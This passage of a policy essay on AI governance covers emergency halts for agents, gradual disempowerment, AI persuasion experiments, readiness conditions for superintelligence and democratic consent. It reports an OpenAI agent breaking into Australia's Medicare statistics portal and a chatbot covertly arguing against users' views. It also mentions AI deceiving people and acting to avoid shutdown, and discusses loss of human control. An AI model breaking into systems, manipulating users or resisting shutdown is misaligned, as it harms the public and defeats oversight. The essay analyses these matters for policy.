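If an agent ignores the rules, whoever runs the computers it uses must be able to stop it. A regulator could require every developer to be able to halt all its agents within, say, ten minutes, and could test this without warning twice a year. The regulator would also need a phone number it can call at any hour, since the Medicare breach occurred at four in the morning.

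Investigators also need guaranteed access. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough independent inquiry requires, among other things, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved to try to reproduce what happened. Investigators now depend largely on the company's goodwill. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the government's plans, "Where are those people in the plan?" The same question could fairly be asked about most AI plans, since a regulator without investigators can do little with its new powers.

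### Public institutions that need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power or behaving worse than its owner intended. Unlike a broken portal, which people eventually notice, this change might never produce an incident to report.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because of elections and laws, and partly because people can withhold what institutions need. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and firms have needed workers and customers. If AI does the work, a government can raise its revenue from AI companies, run its offices with agents and police its streets with fewer officers, so it loses less by neglecting its citizens.

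When people lose influence over the economy, the state or culture, they can lose influence over the other two as well. Firms that earn most of their money from AI can lobby for laws that suit them, while AI systems produce more of the news and entertainment that shapes what voters want. Competition pushes firms and countries to keep replacing people with AI, because those that insist on employing people fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could eventually become permanent.

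Government revenue shows how large the change could be. Individual income taxes and payroll taxes, which come mostly from people's pay, provide more than four-fifths of the US federal government's revenue. If the share in some country fell from 80 to 20 per cent as AI replaced workers, a general strike would threaten only a fifth of the government's income instead of most of it.

Oil states are the closest existing comparison. Some governments funded mainly by oil tax their citizens lightly and give them little say. Norway has a lot of oil and remains one of the world's most democratic countries, but it was a stable democracy before it found any. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government doesn't depend on its citizens for money, but that it is safer to build them beforehand.

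The main objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people would use AI to protect themselves. If AI systems do what their users want, each citizen will have an excellent adviser that can explain what a new law would do and help to organise opposition. People would also keep their votes and property. On this view, humanity would lose control only if alignment failed, so alignment is the problem to work on.

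The objection is strong against the idea that people would gradually become powerless without noticing, but weaker if they notice and still can't agree to stop it. A manager whose AI adviser warns that automation is weakening democracy may automate anyway, because one firm's restraint would make no difference and might bankrupt it. Votes help only as long as officials obey the result, and officials have obeyed partly because they needed the public's cooperation. The argument is a good reason to monitor institutions, but it is a poor basis for predicting a date because nobody has evidence yet about how quickly any of this would happen.

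#### What to watch in a public office

A government could publish the share of its revenue that depends on people's work, alongside the wage share, which its finance ministry should already be tracking. A rapid fall in both would be a sign to legislators that citizens were losing bargaining power, although neither number measures democracy.

A public office can also check whether its officials still make decisions or merely approve them. Suppose an AI system assesses welfare claims and an official must confirm each result. If she confirms 400 in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, and her approval means very little. The office could add claims with deliberate mistakes and count how many she catches. If she catches fewer than nine in ten, the office should give her fewer cases or better information.

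Some protections are worth putting into law before they become inconvenient. A person who loses a benefit should be able to appeal to a human who can reverse the decision. The use of force should still require people who can refuse an unlawful order, because a government that wants to ignore an election currently needs thousands of soldiers and police officers to cooperate.

#### Can AI change what voters think?

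Elections protect people only if voters can make up their own minds. Two experiments in 2026 tested how far AI can influence them. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Donations are better evidence than questionnaire answers because participants had to part with money.

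In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether an everyday assistant could quietly change its users' politics. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved their opinions by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 21 points.

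The weak effect is only partly reassuring. The chatbot argued when the subject came up, and people may not often discuss economic policy with an assistant. An assistant that raised the subject itself might have a larger effect, though its users would be more likely to notice. The experiment also covered one policy over eight weeks, while people may use the same assistant for years. Even a small average effect could influence many people if a company has hundreds of millions of users.

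The large effect of open persuasion is more worrying for now. Many proposals rely on labels that tell people when they are talking to AI or when it is trying to persuade them. Labels are worth having, but the 21-point result suggests that a chatbot can change people's views substantially even when it is open about its purpose. Some of that influence may be healthy, since good arguments should change people's minds. The danger is greater if the arguments are false or if only one side can afford the best model.

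An electoral commission could repeat both experiments every year with the latest models and follow up some months later to see whether the effects last. It could require campaigns to disclose which chatbots they pay for and keep copies of the conversations for auditors, with voters' names removed. It could also check the assistants people use every day for a consistent slant by asking them the same political questions through thousands of test accounts. If the covert effect rose from 1 point to 5, the commission would have grounds to ask for stricter rules before the next election.

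## When is a society ready, and who decides?

A readiness condition is a test that society must pass before anyone takes a further step in AI capability or deployment. The ordering claim needs at least one, because otherwise nobody can tell when to stop waiting. Duignan gives no such test for an "AI-ready" society, so people who agree that society should be ready could still disagree indefinitely about whether it is.

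Suppose a government is deciding whether hospitals may let AI prescribe drugs without a doctor. It could set three kinds of condition:

- A capacity is in place. Every hospital has a pharmacist on duty who can stop the system.
- A risk is below a certain level. The system seriously harms fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients.
- The public has consented. Parliament has voted to allow it.

A system can pass one test and fail the others. The pharmacist may be too busy to notice mistakes, and parliament may approve a dangerous system or reject a safe one.

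An inspector can check in a morning whether the pharmacist is there, but checking risk takes much longer. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients will be seriously harmed, the government would need to see about 30,000 treated without serious harm. It can run that trial because one bad prescription doesn't destroy the health service. Nobody could run a similar trial of a superintelligence if a single failure might kill everyone.

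### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known readiness conditions for advanced AI come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement's launch on 22 October 2025. According to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), the first signers included five Nobel laureates, one of them Acemoglu.

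The Statement sets two conditions for ending the ban, one on risk, which scientists would judge, and one on public consent. It doesn't require institutions to be ready, so courts and schools could be completely unprepared when the ban ended. A long ban would incidentally give them time to adapt, but it could end before they were ready unless the public withheld its consent until then.

The Statement's signers disagree about whether it calls for a ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, calls it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Russell's description is right if developers can realistically meet the conditions, but otherwise the Statement amounts to a permanent ban.

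#### Could scientists agree that it is safe?

Researchers can measure scientific opinion with a survey. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A regulator could say that consensus exists once fewer than 5 per cent of such researchers see that high a chance.

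Somebody would still have to choose the researchers. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban, but a panel without them would know less. Requiring scientists to agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely is also demanding, because they could agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that a company in a hurry would follow it.

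A survey also measures opinions about the risk, and those opinions may be wrong. Scher and colleagues consider a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that the nuclear industry guards against dangers hundreds of times less likely. A limit 200 times lower would be 0.05 per cent, and no expert can reliably tell that from a 0.5 per cent risk for a machine that nobody has built. Scientists might eventually agree, but Scher and colleagues, who describe how such a ban could work, think the ban might have to last for decades.

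#### Could the public agree?

With the Statement, the institute published a survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). A polling firm described "Superhuman AI" to 2,000 American adults, mentioning both enormous benefits and extreme risks, and then asked for their views on it. The survey classed 64 per cent as "not bought in", 16 per cent as "bought in" and 16 per cent as "ambiguous". The "bought in" group wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

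Hardin describes the 64 per cent as wanting no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. But that figure includes the 30 per cent of respondents who said nobody should ever develop it. Only the other 34 per cent would allow it once someone had confirmed it was safe.

The Statement's two conditions are therefore connected. If scientists reached a consensus and all of those 34 per cent accepted it, support would rise from 16 to 50 per cent, or to 66 per cent if the ambiguous group also agreed. The Statement gives no threshold for "strong" buy-in. A government that required 60 per cent might get it, but one that required 75 per cent would also have to persuade some of the people who said never.

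### Measuring a country's capacity

The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework (Gandhi et al., 2025) is a method for checking capacity conditions. An assessor first chooses a danger and defines what resilience to it would mean. The assessor then examines the society's vulnerability (background conditions that make it easier to harm), its capacity to cope in the immediate aftermath of a shock, and its capacity to adapt over the longer term.

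The assessor cannot observe any of these directly, so they next choose indicators to represent them. The data can come from official statistics or from questionnaires for officials and experts. The result can be a score or a label such as "high readiness".

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia for two dangers: cyberattacks, and chemical and biological attacks. These are some of their indicators for cyberattacks:

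| Part of the framework | Indicator | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Businesses with ten or more employees that had a cyberattack | 30.5 per cent (OECD average 19.5) |
| Coping capacity | Software developers on the website GitHub | 1.8 million (19th in the world) |
| Adaptive capacity | Government bodies that met required security practices in 2024 | 15 per cent |

The second indicator is a weak proxy for the number of security specialists, since most programmers don't work in security. Different indicators can also give opposite impressions. A United Nations agency's index puts Australia in its top, "role-modelling" tier for cybersecurity, yet 85 per cent of the country's government bodies fell short of the practices required of them. A minister could cite the index to declare the country ready, while an opponent could use the compliance figure to dispute that.

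Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They describe their choice of indicators as only indicative. They did not calculate a total score, and they had no baseline because they had neither defined an ideal level of resilience nor assessed other countries. Their firmest results are improvements Australia could make, such as strengthening its medical stockpiles and requiring suppliers to screen DNA orders. They considered including loss of control over AI, the danger that most worries many of the Statement's signers, but left it out because they found the definitions too underdeveloped.

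#### What companies contribute

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to companies that sell or deploy AI agents, using 16 indicators. The vulnerability indicators include how much an agent is allowed to do without approval. Coping capacity includes ways to halt an agent quickly and repair the damage, and adaptive capacity includes outside testing and public reports of incidents.

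They tested it on Microsoft by searching 21 public documents for 306 keywords and coding 142 relevant passages by hand. Microsoft did best where resilience also helps sell products, such as security software and tools for identifying agents. It did worse on commitments that could cost it money, such as firm limits on dangerous capabilities, duties to shut agents down, and compensation for people harmed.

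The number of passages about a commitment was a poor guide to its strength. Risk thresholds had 25 passages, more than any other indicator, but many of the most serious scenarios fell into a "sensitive" category, which requires staff to notify someone inside the company but doesn't forbid the use. A company could therefore raise a keyword-based score by writing more about safety. Simons and colleagues also stress that public documents can't prove that a company keeps its promises, or that it lacks a safeguard it hasn't described.

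#### Do the scores predict anything?

Nobody has shown that a good result on either version leads to less harm. For a country, it means only that the things on the list are in place. Simons and colleagues suggest comparing companies' results with databases of AI incidents, but leave this to later research. In the year after the Australian assessment, an OpenAI agent broke into the country's Medicare statistics portal. That fits the weak figure for government security, but one break-in can't validate a framework. Researchers would have to assess many countries and later check whether those with better results suffered less from similar attacks.

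### A condition for Australia

One hypothetical condition, based on the Australian figures, is that government bodies may let AI agents change citizens' records once 90 per cent of those bodies have met the required security practices for two years running.

The share was 15 per cent in 2024. If it rises by 10 percentage points a year, it will pass 90 per cent in 2032, and the country will meet the condition in 2033. At 25 points a year, the country will meet it in 2028. The condition therefore gives officials who want to use agents a good reason to pay for better security.

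It also gives them reasons to cheat. They could weaken the required practices or let each body assess itself. Because each body counts equally, they could also reach 90 per cent by fixing dozens of small agencies while the tax office remained insecure. To prevent this, parliament could write the practices into law, pay outsiders to try to break into the systems of a random sample of bodies, and require every body with more than a million people's records to pass.

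Opponents could turn the same condition into a permanent veto. AI keeps getting better at hacking, so the list of practices has to grow, and each addition makes some bodies fail again. An opponent could keep proposing sensible additions. A finance minister who disliked the project could refuse to pay for the upgrades. Freezing the list would stop the first tactic, but the country's defenses would then be designed only for the attacks of 2026.

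A reasonable compromise would be to give bodies two years to adopt any new practice before it counts, and to let the whole condition lapse after five years unless parliament renews it. Officials who wanted agents early might then try to wait for the condition to lapse. But parliament would have to vote on whether the country was still too exposed, and voters would know to blame parliament if it was wrong.

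This condition would delay the use of AI in Australian government offices, but it wouldn't delay AGI, because Australia doesn't develop frontier models. The United States or China could attach a similar condition to training a more powerful model. But the condition would be much less relevant there, since secure government offices would do little to make a superintelligence controllable. Capacity conditions work best for particular uses of AI, where officials can see which capacity each use needs.

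### Is AGI a goal that democracies should allow?

Somebody has to set these conditions and decide when society has met them. Philosopher Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, argue in *AGI and Democracy* (2024) that the public should first decide whether anyone should pursue AGI at all.

Lazar and Pascal argue that in a democracy people govern together as equals. AGI could change everyone's work, politics and culture more than any earlier invention, and its arrival is a choice that a few people at a few companies are now making. They conclude that the pursuit of AGI is undemocratic unless the public explicitly approves it. They want "a democratic greenlight, not just guardrails", and cite human cloning as a technology that societies have held back.

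One could reply that nobody voted on smartphones or social media either. Free societies usually let people build whatever the law doesn't forbid, and few would want a referendum on every invention. Lazar and Pascal therefore need a reason to treat AGI differently, which they give in the second half of their essay.

If AGI is better than most people at every cognitive task, it will probably be better at governing too. People will be tempted to let it run public services, then let it choose which problems to work on, and finally let it set society's priorities. This could happen even if the AI did exactly what its users wanted. Lazar and Pascal doubt that human oversight would prevent it, because research on automation has found people who supervise machines often fail to step in when they should. The welfare official in the previous section, who has 72 seconds to check each claim, would have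 this problem.

This is a good reason to treat AGI as a constitutional question, but a weaker reason to stop it from being built, because a country could have AGI and still forbid it to govern. It's hard to know whether people would keep to such a rule once AGI was clearly better at governing.

Lazar and Pascal also distinguish democratic "inputs" from democratic control. A company that invites the public's views still chooses which questions to ask and what to do with the answers. Lazar and Pascal want a well-funded public developer to work alongside the private ones. That would give citizens more say over one AGI project but also add another competitor to the race.

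Lazar's more recent *Navigating the AGI Reckoning* is less one-sided. He thinks AI could help authoritarian governments dominate the world, or could be "our best hope" of escaping the crises that democracies already face. If both are possible, the public has even more reason to want a say, but it might well vote for AGI.

#### Should researchers drop the goal?

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) address AI researchers instead of voters. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse. One is an "illusion of consensus", in which people use the same word for different goals. Another is the "goal lottery", in which money or luck determines what researchers work on. Their example is OpenAI's definition of AGI, which measures progress by economic value. A third is "generality debt", in which a developer postpones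 deciding what a system is for because it can supposedly do anything. The others are bad science, hidden value judgements and the exclusion of people outside the field.

They want researchers to pursue several specific goals and to involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them. For example, a team could try to detect a particular cancer earlier, and doctors and patients could then judge whether it had succeeded.

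Their criticism is a problem for Lazar and Pascal's greenlight. Definitions of AGI differ so much that voters asked to approve "AGI" would not all be voting on the same thing. A vote on a specific step, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human approval, would be much clearer.

The paper's repeated warnings about hype have aged badly, because the pursuit of general ability has since produced remarkable science. In November 2026, according to DeepTech, a mathematician working with Claude, a general-purpose model, proved the Riemann hypothesis. The question of who should choose the goal is still a good one, and it matters more now that companies seem likely to reach that goal.

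### What Americans say about the pace

Most Americans think AI is advancing too fast. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults in September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans held this view. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the totals. The table compares these totals with those in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) and with a Fox News poll of registered voters described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025).

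| Poll | The choice people had | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
| Pew, February 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, or not sure | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about right, 16% not sure |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI in the United States is developing too fast, too slow or about right | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |

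The wording of the question matters less than one might expect. Pew recorded 16 per cent of respondents as "not sure" and AP-NORC recorded almost none, yet nearly the same share in both polls thought AI was moving too fast. The Fox News question produced the largest majority, perhaps because it offered only two options and "careful" sounds better than "rapid".

Americans also seem less worried about China than their government is. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 43 per cent thought it very or extremely important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

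These answers are good evidence that Americans are uneasy about the pace of AI, but weaker evidence that they would accept a particular delay. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that they want to slow AI development but not stop it, which leaves open how much they would slow it and what they would give up to do so. It would be more useful to ask people whether they would accept new medicines arriving two years later if that cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10 to 6 per cent. Many people who think AI is moving too fast might say no.

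### What citizens' assemblies have produced

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen people, gives them information about an issue and time to discuss it, and asks for recommendations. Duignan suggested using these assemblies to discuss whether a society is ready for advanced AI. A few public bodies and universities have already organised deliberations on less dramatic questions about AI.

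The Swiss university EPFL held an assembly of 40 people from French-speaking Switzerland. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that they produced 20 proposals, mainly on privacy, transparency and human control, and that a separate survey questioned 734 residents. The organisers started with 7,000 random addresses from the national statistics office. People who agree to join an assembly on AI are probably more interested in it than other residents, so even a random draw doesn't produce a perfect cross-section.

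Forty people are also far too few for an opinion poll. If half of them supported a proposal, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points. An assembly is useful mainly because its members can hear evidence, question experts and explain their reasons, which poll respondents can't do.

California tried a larger and looser version. In May 2026 it opened its online deliberation programme, Engaged California, to every resident. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the three themes with the most support: making AI companies answer for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. Residents chose whether to join, so those with strong opinions had the most reason to take part. The governor's office says the recommendations will help guide policy, which leaves the state free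 to ignore them. In Lazar and Pascal's terms, Californians have provided inputs without gaining control.

Both exercises were mostly about how to govern AI, not whether or when anyone should build AGI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes an assembly to make that decision. The assembly would represent the whole world's population and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* proposes something more modest, a permanent assembly on AI for the United Kingdom.

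A permanent assembly would be more useful than a one-off assembly because views formed in 2026 could be out of date by 2028. It would be more useful still if the government had to reply to each recommendation within, say, three months and explain any refusal. Without that requirement, the assembly could have as little effect on policy as the genome project's ethics research did.

### Does the public know enough?

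People get important facts about AI wrong. In Pew's June 2026 survey, only 12 per cent of Americans thought their country was ahead of China in developing AI, and 36 per cent thought China was ahead, although the leading models are American. In a YouGov poll (2026), 47 per cent of people aged 45 and over said AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning.

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge of what AI can already do. Of those who scored high, 79 per cent thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of those who scored low. It seems that people would be more cautious if they were better informed.

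But the quiz included questions on whether AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, and "yes" counted as correct. People who already feared AI were probably more likely to get those questions right. Other measures of knowledge gave the opposite result. Among people who described their knowledge as advanced or expert, 46 per cent supported unrestricted development, as did 52 per cent of those who work in AI. We therefore can't infer from the survey what a better-informed public would want.

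A stronger reply is that experts have special knowledge of only one of the decision's two parts. They can estimate the chance that a system will cause a disaster. How much risk to accept for longer lives or higher incomes is a judgement about values, and an AI researcher has no more right to make it than a bus driver does. Scientists could therefore report their estimates and disagreements, and a legislature could set the acceptable level of risk before it saw the results for a particular model. This order would make it harder to choose a limit to suit a favoured system.

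### Whose consent counts?

Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, but an American company's superintelligence could affect everyone. A vote in the United States would give American companies permission without giving anyone in Kenya or Brazil a say, and a Kenyan vote against superintelligence wouldn't stop anyone in California.

Requiring every country to consent would make agreement unlikely. The United Nations has 193 members. Even if each had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing and decided independently, the chance that all would agree would be only about 14 per cent. A single government could also demand money in return for its vote. Any workable rule therefore has to let some countries act over the objections of others.

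Scher and colleagues accept this openly. An executive council would govern their proposed halt, with the United States and China as its first members. They argue that those two countries have most of the power over AI and that a small council can respond quickly. That is realistic, but it would leave two governments, one of them unelected, to decide when the halt ends for everyone. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation made part of international AI governance. These forums could at least record other countries' objections before the council votes.

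One country's consent is enough for many smaller decisions. Australians can decide whether agents may change Australian records, and New Yorkers can decide whether eight-year-olds should use chatbots at school. Consent across borders is necessary only when a system could do serious harm in countries that never approved it, as superintelligence and powerful hacking models clearly could.

### Doing nothing is also a choice

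A demand for consent does not necessarily favour waiting, because a pause also affects people who never agreed to it, such as patients hoping for a cure. Lazar and Pascal make the same point about continuing development, which they call a choice that societies are "already making passively, by default".

Consent is therefore not a basis for deciding what should happen until people have been asked. One argument for waiting is that a government can end a pause, while nobody may be able to undo the release of a superintelligence. This argument is less convincing because people would die during the pause.
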